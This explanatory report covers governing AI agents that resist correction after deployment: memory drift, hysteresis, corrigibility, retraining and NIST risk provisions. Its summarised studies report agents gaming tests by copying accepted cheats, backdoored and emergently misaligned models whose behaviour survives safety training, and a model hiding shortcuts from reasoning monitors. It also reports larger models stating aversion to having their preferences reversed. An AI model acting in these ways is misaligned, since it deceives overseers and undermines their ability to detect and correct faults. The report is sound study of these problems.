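# Governing AI systems that become hard to correct after deployment

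## What makes an AI system hard to correct after deployment?

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and technical practices people use to try to keep AI systems safe and accountable. Much of it follows a sequence that regulators also apply to medicines and machinery: assess the product, release it, watch for problems, then repair or withdraw it if they arise. Repair and withdrawal may not work for a growing class of AI systems. Some change as people use them, some exist in copies that nobody can recall, and some are so embedded in an organisation's work that switching them off would itself cause harm.

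### What can change after release

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a very large network of numerical values called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of the network influences the next, and they hold what the model has learned. Training sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

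An AI system is a model that developers have combined with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. A system prompt is a standing text instruction that the developer or a business customer places before every conversation. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a payment service. A persistent agent also keeps notes between tasks, including the user's preferences, past events and its own summaries of earlier work. These notes are its stored memory. The surrounding software gives the model some of these notes when a new task begins, so the agent's behaviour can change while the model's weights stay the same.

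| Part | Who can change it after release | How easily a reviewer can inspect and undo a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; anyone with a copy, if the model is open-weight (free to download and run) | Hard to interpret except by testing behaviour; a saved earlier version helps |
| System prompt | The developer or the business that deploys the system; in some designs, the agent | Easy to read, compare and restore |
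| Stored memory | The agent during ordinary use, and often its user | Readable, but the effect on later decisions is hard to foresee |

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tries to put numbers on the differences between such layers. The proposed score for how hard a layer is to govern is

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, $r$ how reversible it is and $o$ how visible. The small constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. An agent's written self-description, which works much like a system prompt, changes more often than anything else and still scores 0.02, because anyone can read it and put the old text back. Memory scores 0.61. Weights that change while the agent is in use score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the figures are a way of ranking the layers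 and measure no actual system. The ranking is plausible all the same, and it is awkward for anyone whose oversight consists mainly of reading prompts.

### Path dependence, drift and hysteresis

Suppose two employees of an online retailer each ask an agent to merge a supplier's product list into the shop's live catalogue. Both agents run on the same model with the same system prompt, but one runs a full check of the data first, while the other picks the quick check. The agents differ only in their stored memory. The second employee once mentioned skimming novels and hating queues, and the agent kept a note of it.

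*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on 105 scenarios of this kind, in fields including healthcare, finance and law. Each model did each task with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of an irrelevant personal trait such as impatience or thrift. Neutral memories changed 5 to 12 per cent of the critical settings from the no-memory choice to a worse one, and trait memories changed 38 to 83 per cent. The researchers had refined every scenario to make the effect as large as possible, so the figures show what memories can do in bad cases but are a poor guide to ordinary use. Part of the effect also comes from words shared between the memories and the task. When the researchers used memories from other scenarios that shared no words with the task, 85 per cent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only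 41 per cent in GPT-5.4. Still, an auditor who read the retailer's system prompt and tested a fresh copy of the model would find nothing wrong with either agent.

The retailer's agents illustrate path dependence, in which a system's present behaviour depends on the order of past events as well as its current inputs and settings. Strictly, the example shows only that past events matter, not that their order does. The effect of order is most visible within a single task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's work as a path in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. For example, an agent that opens the payroll file before emailing a supplier may include salaries in the email, a risk that doesn't arise if it sends the email first.

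In principle, a reviewer who counts an agent's memory as another input does not need to consider its history separately. But this helps only if the reviewer has the agent's notes and can foresee their effect, and before release those notes do not exist yet.

Drift is gradual change in a system's behaviour or performance after someone has assessed it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) traces one form to repeated summarising of the agent's memory. Each time the agent condenses its notes, it loses some detail, and what remains moves further from the facts. Feedback can also cause drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the example of one needlessly long answer that stays in the agent's record and serves as a precedent, which makes the next answer long as well. An agent may behave differently on two runs of the same task even when nothing has changed, so measurements of drift need to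 allow for this variation. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which studies what happens when an operator swaps the model underneath an agent, counts only differences larger than the ordinary variation between repeat runs.

Hysteresis is the part of a change in behaviour that remains after its cause has gone. If the retailer told its agents to put speed first for some months and then deleted that instruction, the notes the agents made in those months would remain and can still affect what they do. Tallam measures hysteresis as the distance from the original behaviour after the undo, divided by the distance before it. Zero means the undo fully restored the original behaviour, and one means it had no effect. A small first experiment, which the next section examines, gave 0.68. Drift and hysteresis don't always occur together. An agent may drift a long way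 and return fully once its operator wipes its memory, or it may change once, abruptly, and never fully return.

### Steerability, correctability and corrigibility

Steerability is how reliably an intervention, such as an instruction or retraining, changes a system's behaviour as intended. The retailer would naturally start by adding a line to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore irrelevant personal notes. Dabas and colleagues tested defences like this one and filters that screen memories for relevance, and found that neither fully solves the problem. So an agent can follow most instructions well and still be poorly steerable on the specific behaviour that needs fixing.

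Correctability is the degree to which the people responsible for a deployed system can find a fault in it and then repair, stop or withdraw the system with the intended result. It depends on the system itself and on logs, staff, contracts and legal powers.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, which is different from how hard the system is to correct. The term comes from research on how very capable future systems might behave. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calls an agent corrigible if it does not resist attempts by authorised parties to change the goals and constraints it started with. There is some evidence that this disposition cannot be taken for granted. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited the preferences of a range of language models and found that larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences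 reversed. Those are stated preferences of models that developers have since replaced, and the paper does not conclude that the models resisted changes.

A model's willingness to accept correction (its corrigibility) and people's ability to correct it vary independently. Even a perfectly corrigible model is beyond correction if strangers run it on their own computers and don't want to update it. A model that isn't corrigible may still be quite correctable while it sits on one company's servers and has no means of interfering with the people who run them. Corrigibility also doesn't settle whose corrections a model should accept. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to build goals that lead a system to accept updates, warns that someone could use the same openness to redirect the system from broadly beneficial goals to private ones.

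Lock-in is a state in which leaving an earlier choice has become very costly or impossible. The term usually describes people and organisations, while hysteresis describes the system, and lock-in can occur even if the AI has not changed. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, gives the example of a public service that must rewrite applications, move large datasets, rebuild its fine-tuned models and retrain staff before it can leave its cloud provider.

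### Three sources of difficulty

Under these definitions, "hard to correct" can mean three things. The system may retain the effects of past events, the people responsible for it may be unable to reach every copy or user, or institutions may notice, decide or act too late. Each problem can occur on its own, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

Retained effects are a problem even for an operator with full access, because undoing the visible change leaves its consequences in place. Tallam concludes that reviewers should set their schedule by the deepest layer that is changing, since every week of delay gives an edited prompt more time to shape the memory beneath it. Divided control makes this worse. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* describes a set-up in which the memory and standing rules belong to the business that deploys the agent. A developer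 who discovers a fault can replace the model, but the notes that the faulty model wrote may remain in thousands of customers' files.

An operator who knows what is wrong with a system and has a working fix may still have no way to deliver it. Open-weight models are the clearest case. Bengio and colleagues observe that nobody can recall such a model once its developer has released it, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the resulting spread of risk irreversible and for that reason treats it as a shared international problem. Keeping the weights private only partly solves this problem. Through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, outsiders can reproduce some of a private model's abilities in a model of their own, and later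 corrections to the original do not carry over.

Institutions can fail to correct an AI system even when it is simple and every copy is within reach. Someone has to notice the fault, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold the relevant information. Someone also needs the authority and staff to act on it, and Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to exercise them. Tran calls the institutional counterpart of corrigibility in machines "authoritative corrigibility", meaning that evidence of error can reach a body with the power to demand a response and carry out the correction. It is hard to say how often this happens, because Tran's survey of international indicators found plenty of data on resources such as computing and skills but almost none on whether corrections take place.

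### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to control a technology predates AI. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that attempts at control face a dilemma. Early on, when change is easy, nobody knows enough about the harmful effects to justify it. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could easily have altered it, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and it is one way a technology becomes locked in.

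Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so waiting for that evidence leaves society exposed. They add that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, so the rules, like the technology, can become hard to change.

Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting, so he advised accepting ignorance and making decisions that are easy to correct. On his account, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover an error quickly and at low cost, and when the harm it does is small and soon removed. He regarded favouring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his warning signs of an inflexible technology: long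 lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI fits this list only partly. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, but its operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

Croy raises a serious objection to the advice to take the most correctable path. Flexibility costs money, and someone must decide how much to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it, so the advice gives no guidance just when it should matter most. Collingridge's partial reply was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will fare in the world. Croy answers that this does not justify the expense, since only some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be can show that flexibility is worth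 paying for. Croy's own, more modest position is that prediction is a matter of degree and that some of the options under development should always be correctable.

The objection seems weaker for AI than it was for the car, because several facts about how correctable a system will be are known at release. A developer who publishes weights knows that they can't be recalled. A business that lets an agent write its own memories can decide beforehand whether to keep dated copies of them. It is still uncertain how much these precautions will help, and Croy is right that estimating this requires some forecasting.

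The power to reverse a decision is of little use once the harm is done, a limit that an article on AI governance in Just Security describes as the "barn door" problem. Collingridge could also assume that knowledge accumulates as a technology spreads, since one car of a given model is much like the next. Persistent agents can differ from one another and change over time, so what an inspector learns about one of the retailer's agents may not hold for the other, or for the same agent six months later. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in correcting it, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would prevail over more powerful interests.

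Present-day AI governance relies on four main instruments to keep correction possible:

- Risk management frameworks set out which dangers an organisation will look for and what it will do when it finds them.
- Review before release consists of the tests and decisions that determine whether and how a developer may deploy a model or system.
- Re-approval rules determine when a change to a system is large enough to require a new assessment.
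- Withdrawal powers allow a company or an authority to end the use of a deployed system and, in a recall, to retrieve or disable copies already in other hands.

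## Do the effects of a change last after the change is undone?

An online retailer that has told its agents to put speed first can delete the instruction in a minute. Few researchers have directly tested whether agents then go back to running full checks. Tallam's experiments, which produced the hysteresis ratio of 0.68, come closest, but they support a narrower conclusion than a reader might draw from that number.

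### Five layers and a partial undo

Tallam divides a persistent agent into five layers. The first two are pretraining and post-training, which set the model's weights before release. The third is self-narrative, a written description of the agent's character and priorities that the surrounding software loads into every task. The fourth is memory, and the fifth is any change to the weights during use, such as when an agent fine-tunes itself on its own past work. The agent's state at time $t$, written $x_t$, is the condition of all five layers at that moment.

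Changes tend to spread from one layer to the next. An edited self-description affects which events the agent records, the records affect its later decisions, and in some designs those decisions become training data.

Tallam writes $R_k$ for an undo that restores every layer down to layer $k$ and leaves the deeper ones alone. If $D$ is the distance between two states, added up over the five layers, and $\varepsilon$ is again a tiny constant, the hysteresis ratio is

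$$H_k = \frac{D\left(x_{t_0},\, R_k(x_{t_1})\right)}{D(x_{t_0},\, x_{t_1}) + \varepsilon}$$

$R_3$ restores only the self-description. If memory has changed in the meantime, $H_3$ is above zero by definition, because $R_3$ does not restore memory. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the remaining difference in stored state affects what the agent does, so this needs an experiment.

### What the two experiments measured

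The first experiment used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. Under its original self-description, the agent was supposed to be careful and open about uncertainty, and under the edited one it was supposed to be decisive and use as few caveats as possible. After the edit, Tallam sent the agent messages from a user who wanted quick answers and let it decide what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Each version of the agent answered five awkward workplace questions, such as whether to release a software fix after only brief testing. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

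| Version of the agent | Decisive, low-caveat trait | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory (control) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

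The published ratio comes from the first column of scores:

$$\hat{H}_3 = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

About two-thirds of the shift remained after the change was undone, but the exact figure depends on which column is used. The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias towards action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. With five questions and one model, none of these estimates deserves much weight.

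A bigger problem is that one message asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness" for this team. An agent that stays brisk after the edit is undone may be following that request, which nobody withdrew. That would not be hysteresis, which requires the effect to last after its cause is gone. To rule this out, the experiment needed a control agent that kept its original description throughout and received the same messages. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect.

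The judge also scored how well each answer matched the agent's current self-description, and that score fell from 7.0 in the control to 3.6 after the undo. An operator who restored the text without testing the agent would have had one that behaved quite differently from its self-description.

In a second experiment, a pilot, Tallam removed the user's requests. The memory was now a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the test questions. Two models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each answered ten questions in the same four versions, three times, for 240 answers in total. Instead of a judge, Tallam used a program that turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the control's answer to the same question. On this measure, the hysteresis ratio was 0.784 for GPT-4o-mini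 and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The lower ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals were 0.719 and 0.744, far above the pass mark of 0.30 that Tallam had set two days earlier.

Tallam acknowledges that these high ratios may have little to do with any lasting effect of the edit. One confound is length. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control but only 575 after the undo, and the model may well have imitated its 50 short stored answers. A second measure, which counts the character changes needed to turn one answer into another, gave even higher ratios of 0.917 and 0.954, but Tallam gives it less weight because it is so sensitive to length. The other confound is that any change of context may alter what a model writes, and after the undo the agent still had 50 notes in its context that the control lacked.

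The pilot's design seems to rule out reading its result as hysteresis. Tallam wrote the 50 notes in advance, so the edited self-description did not affect them. An agent with the original description and those notes receives exactly the same text whether or not anyone once edited the description. The pilot therefore measured how far 50 irrelevant notes shift a model's answers. That is useful to know, and it fits what Dabas and colleagues found about irrelevant memories.

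A planned follow-up of 2,700 answers adds a version that replaces the notes with meaningless filler, which should show how much of the shift comes from extra text of any kind. A fairer test of hysteresis would compare agents that wrote their own notes about the same events, some with the edit active and some without it.

### Incomplete rollback and real irreversibility

The follow-up also includes a version with the original description restored and the memory cleared, but its result is known in advance. The companies that provide these models keep nothing between requests, so the model receives only what the agent's software sends. With the description restored and the memory empty, the software sends what it sent on the first day. If the model itself hasn't changed, its answers can differ from the original ones only by chance.

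If an agent's weights are fixed, any effect that lasts after a change is undone is stored in a file that the operator did not restore. This is incomplete rollback, which a more thorough operator could fix. The change would be truly irreversible only if the operator had no way to bring back the earlier behaviour. Neither of Tallam's experiments found this, and neither was capable of finding it.

The distinction is less reassuring in practice because each way of repairing the memory has drawbacks. Emptying it also destroys useful notes, such as the retailer's record of which suppliers send faulty data. Restoring a dated copy loses only what came later, but the operator must know when the trouble began, and gradual drift has no obvious starting date. Deleting bad notes one by one requires auditors to recognise them, and few would see a remark about skimming novels as a problem. If the operator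 kept no earlier copies, the change is irreversible.

Even a complete rollback restores only what is inside the system. If the retailer's agent has emailed the payroll file to a supplier, restoring the agent's files does not recall the email, or reverse a payment or a sale at the wrong price. A rollback can also cause new errors, because the restored agent has no record of the deleted period and may order the same stock twice.

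The agent also resumes work in an environment it helped shape before the rollback. Its inbox holds replies to messages it has no record of sending, and other agents may have stored conclusions from its work. These replies and conclusions can bring back the effects of the deleted period even though the agent's own state has been fully restored.

### History that comes in from other agents

Shared records are one such route. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agent's instructions were to report a task it could not complete and not to write code to fit the tests. No model's weights changed during the experiments.

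When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, a shared file listed what each teammate had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too.

Some agents in Vaid's experiments still cheated after approval of an earlier cheat was withdrawn or refused. In one experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised, and copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. This is probably because the record gave the agents a working method as well as a sign that cheating was allowed, and the audit withdrew only the sign. This too is incomplete rollback, because the cheat's code stayed in the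 file. Vaid leaves open whether deleting the code would stop the spread.

The timing of a warning made a large difference. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat that carried no label, 20 per cent of agents went on to cheat. When the same warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent did.

The habit seems to carry over to new tasks mostly through the text of the conversation, and starting a new conversation removes most of the effect. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, with nothing in the record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where no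 submission carried a label, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

Vaid used only programming problems, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and ran most experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models vary a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These differences between models may not hold in every setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

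### Order and inertia

Vaid's agents differed in what they had seen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, come closer to isolating the effect of order. They had 50 agents, most of the time running on GPT-5, play a game in which joining an activity is worth more when others join as well. An agent's payoff from joining is

$$U = \theta + \beta N - p$$

where $\theta$ is the value of the activity to that agent alone, $N$ the number of others who join, $\beta$ the strength of the network effect and $p$ the price. In the standard economic theory each price implies one correct forecast of how many will join, and earlier prices are irrelevant.

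The agents' forecasts depended heavily on earlier prices. Liu and colleagues presented the same set of prices in different orders and let the agents see previous rounds. With a strong network effect and the longest history, the typical error was about 5 participants when prices moved steadily up or down. It was 9.1 when prices started near the middle and swung outwards, and 13.9 when the agents saw that sequence in reverse. This is path dependence in the strict sense, since only the order of the prices differed. The figures are more useful for comparison than as exact values, because the paper gives the longest history as six rounds in one passage and thirteen in another.

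The game never undid a change, so it provides no evidence of hysteresis (effects that last after a change is undone). It does show that dependence on history can be useful. With falling prices and a strong network effect, the typical error dropped from 17.2 to 5.0 as the agents saw more of the past. An operator who wiped the agents' memories as a precaution would lose that benefit.

How long an agent takes to recover can also be a design choice. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave an agent a numerical "mood" outside the model. A simple program estimated the tone $\hat{a}_t$ of each exchange, the mood $a_t$ moved towards it, and the software told the model its current mood before the next reply. The update rule includes momentum:

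$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + (1-\mu)(\hat{a}_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}$$

Here $u$ is the speed at which the mood is changing, and a larger $\mu$ means more inertia.

In a scripted conversation of 25 turns, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the downward and upward paths of the AI system's mood. This area was zero with no stored mood, 4.36 with a stored mood but no momentum, 6.85 with momentum $\mu = 0.8$, and 21.19 with $\mu = 0.95$. At $\mu = 0.8$, the mood turned positive again in all five runs as soon as the user became conciliatory, but at $\mu = 0.95$ it had not turned positive again by the end of any run.

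The update rule implies that the high-inertia agent would have recovered if the friendly tone had held steady for long enough. Under a steady tone, the gap between mood and tone is multiplied by roughly $\sqrt{\mu}$ each turn, with some oscillation, so it halves in about 6 turns at $\mu = 0.8$ and about 27 turns at $\mu = 0.95$. The conversation ended only 11 turns after the user turned friendly, so an observer could easily have mistaken a slow recovery for a permanent change. The same mistake is possible with any deployed agent. However, Subaharan wrote the inertia into the software, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary agents have it.

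### Does retraining remove an unwanted behaviour?

An operator cannot remove an unwanted behaviour from a model's weights as they would delete a note. A developer who saved an earlier version of the weights can restore it exactly, but this discards every later improvement and does not help if the fault was there from the start. Developers usually try to correct the behaviour with more training instead.

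Early evidence was discouraging. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because they had planted the behaviour deliberately, the study left open whether such training would remove unintended faults.

Since 2025, much of the research has been about emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Some later work suggested that a small amount of training on good examples could reverse the effect.

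Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The results at first suggested that about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and that the model then stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. That would have been a welcome form of hysteresis, because the benefit of the safe training would have lasted after the training was reversed.

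But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. This is some reason to doubt claims that a few dozen examples can fix a model.

More extensive retraining can work much better. In one experiment from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned models learned from a well-behaved "teacher" model. With a broad set of training text, their rate of misaligned answers fell to 1 per cent or less. The rate came close to zero even when the training text consisted of 800 of the examples that had caused the misalignment. The tests used medical and financial tasks, similar to the material that had caused the misalignment, so the results are more convincing than if the tests had used general questions.

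Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, searched more thoroughly for lasting effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. With the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for answers formatted as Python code, which resembles the insecure-code training, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

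This remnant is small, since 0.41 per cent is about ten of the 2,400 answers collected (100 answers to each of eight questions, in three training runs). When Dubiński and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent harmless conversation, 25.0 per cent of its answers were misaligned under the same prompt, and fewer than 0.4 per cent without it. So training on good examples afterwards seems to remove nearly all of the behaviour, while mixing in a few good examples mostly hides it. In both cases a clean score on standard questions is poor evidence that the behaviour has gone, because what remains appears when a prompt resembles the bad training data, and a developer who let that data in by accident may not know which prompts to test.

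A similar pattern appeared in a more realistic setting. A team from Anthropic and Redwood Research that included Hubinger (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production work. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but Dubiński and colleagues count the result as another case in which misalignment survived in particular contexts.

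Training can also remove the signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text to catch cheating. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

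If that 26 per cent is a fair guide to the total number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

$$\frac{1.26 \times 36.4}{11.2} \approx 4.1$$

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the difference. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any production model. Still, the result is bad for correctability because the fault remained while the developer's main way of spotting it became less reliable.

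### Capability and steerability

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, argues that models do not necessarily become harder to correct as they become more capable, although these results might suggest that they do, and that researchers should measure whether this happens. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to take the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. Hoscilowicz asks whether people can reliably increase or reduce such behaviour, whatever its inner cause.

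The experiment tested six versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, in two sizes, on 76 written scenarios designed to bring this behaviour out. Each scenario ended with one of two short additions to the prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other demanded transparency and forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and self-replication. A judge model then labelled the answers. The larger instruction-trained model showed the unwanted behaviour in 81.69 per cent of answers with the first addition and 2.82 per cent with the second.

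Training a model to follow instructions made it much easier to steer. The gap between the two additions was 78.87 percentage points for the larger instruction-trained model, compared with 34.65 points for the same model before that training. The evidence on model size is weaker, because with the restraining addition the larger instruction-trained model scored 2.82 per cent and the smaller one 4.23 per cent, a difference of about one scenario. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few points. Some of the improvement came from refusals, which made up about a fifth of the larger model's answers under the restraining addition.

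The results are compatible with the claim that capability need not reduce steerability, but they provide only limited support for it. The larger model has 30 billion parameters and is well short of the strongest systems now in use. Each scenario was also a single exchange of text, with no memory and no earlier change to undo. High sensitivity to a few sentences has drawbacks as well as benefits in a persistent agent. If two lines at the end of a prompt can change a model's behavior this much, lines in its memory may do so as well, including lines that nobody meant as instructions.

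Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably builders and legitimate users can get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, which is how easily attackers can get behaviour the builders have ruled out. A system that is both correctable and secure needs high authorised steerability and low unauthorised steerability. In the experiment, the same simple technique worked in both directions.

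The conflict is sharpest for open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can retrain them as well as write prompts. Hoscilowicz reviews several ways to separate the two kinds of steering. A developer could try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or release weights that lose their general abilities when someone fine-tunes them. Running the model in encrypted form would also protect the weights, but for large models this is still at least thousands of times too slow. The only method in wide use is to keep the weights private, which lets the provider update safeguards over time but does not stop attacks through prompts. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can publish a repaired version, but the repair may be fragile. In Rao and colleagues' length-matched experiment, more fine-tuning on the bad examples brought the misalignment back, and anyone with a copy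 of the weights can do this kind of fine-tuning.

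## What do risk management frameworks assume about control?

An organisation planning how to watch, repair and switch off an AI system can start from a risk management framework, a published set of practices for finding and handling risks. The best-known American one is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance. Congress instructed NIST to produce the framework, and organisations may use as much or as little of it as they like.

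### How the NIST framework works

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", the online retailer would decide who is responsible for its agents and how much risk it will accept. Under "map", it would write down what the agents are for and whom they affect, then decide whether to go ahead. Under "measure", it would test the agents before and during use. Under "manage", it would choose which risks to deal with and respond when something goes wrong. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome the organisation should achieve.

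In the framework's Core, NIST tells organisations to repeat risk management throughout a system's life and warns them against treating it as a checklist. Critics who describe this kind of framework as a one-off assessment are therefore being unfair to NIST. One subcategory, Measure 3.1, covers "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", and another covers risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. NIST also acknowledges in the framework's summary that the complexity of AI systems makes failures hard to detect and respond to.

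NIST expects surprises. Seven of the subcategories concern what an organisation can do before and after a surprise, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Provision | Outcome NIST asks for | What must be true of the system | What must be true of the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | A written account of intended purposes, users and settings | Its real use stays close to that account | It knows how people use the system and keeps the account current |
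| Measure 2.3 | Good performance in conditions similar to deployment | Its behaviour in tests carries over to later use | It can reproduce those conditions, including any stored memory |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring in production | Faults leave visible traces | It has the logs, knows what normal looks like and has people to investigate |
| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, and evidence that the system can fail safely | A safe state exists and the system can reach it | It has set a limit on acceptable risk and rehearsed failures |
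| Manage 2.3 | Procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk | There is an acceptable state to return to | It saved that state and can tell when the trouble began |
| Manage 2.4 | Means to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | Every running copy is within reach and stops on command | Someone has the authority to act, and the work can go on without the system |
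| Govern 1.7 | Safe procedures for decommissioning | Removing it does not break other systems or leave working copies behind | It knows what depends on the system |

These conditions are my reading of what each provision needs, since NIST states outcomes and leaves the means to the organisation.

 

For an ordinary program most of them are easy to meet. A persistent agent strains nearly all of them.

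### Where persistent agents strain the provisions

Manage 2.4 applies when a system's performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, so it depends on the purpose written under Map 1.1. If the retailer writes only that its agents "manage supplier data", an agent that skips the full check is still within its intended use. A purpose that requires a full check before every merge would expose the change. NIST sensibly expects organisations to revisit the map as uses change, but a retailer that keeps rewriting the purpose to match what its agents now do will never find a departure from it.

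Measure 2.3 is difficult because the conditions of deployment include memories that the agent has not yet formed. A fresh copy of the retailer's agent would pass a test that the same agent might fail six months later. Testing new agents with copies of older agents' memories would partly address this. NIST may make such tests easier to design. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on standard ones. The retailer would still decide whether to include older agents' memories in its tests.

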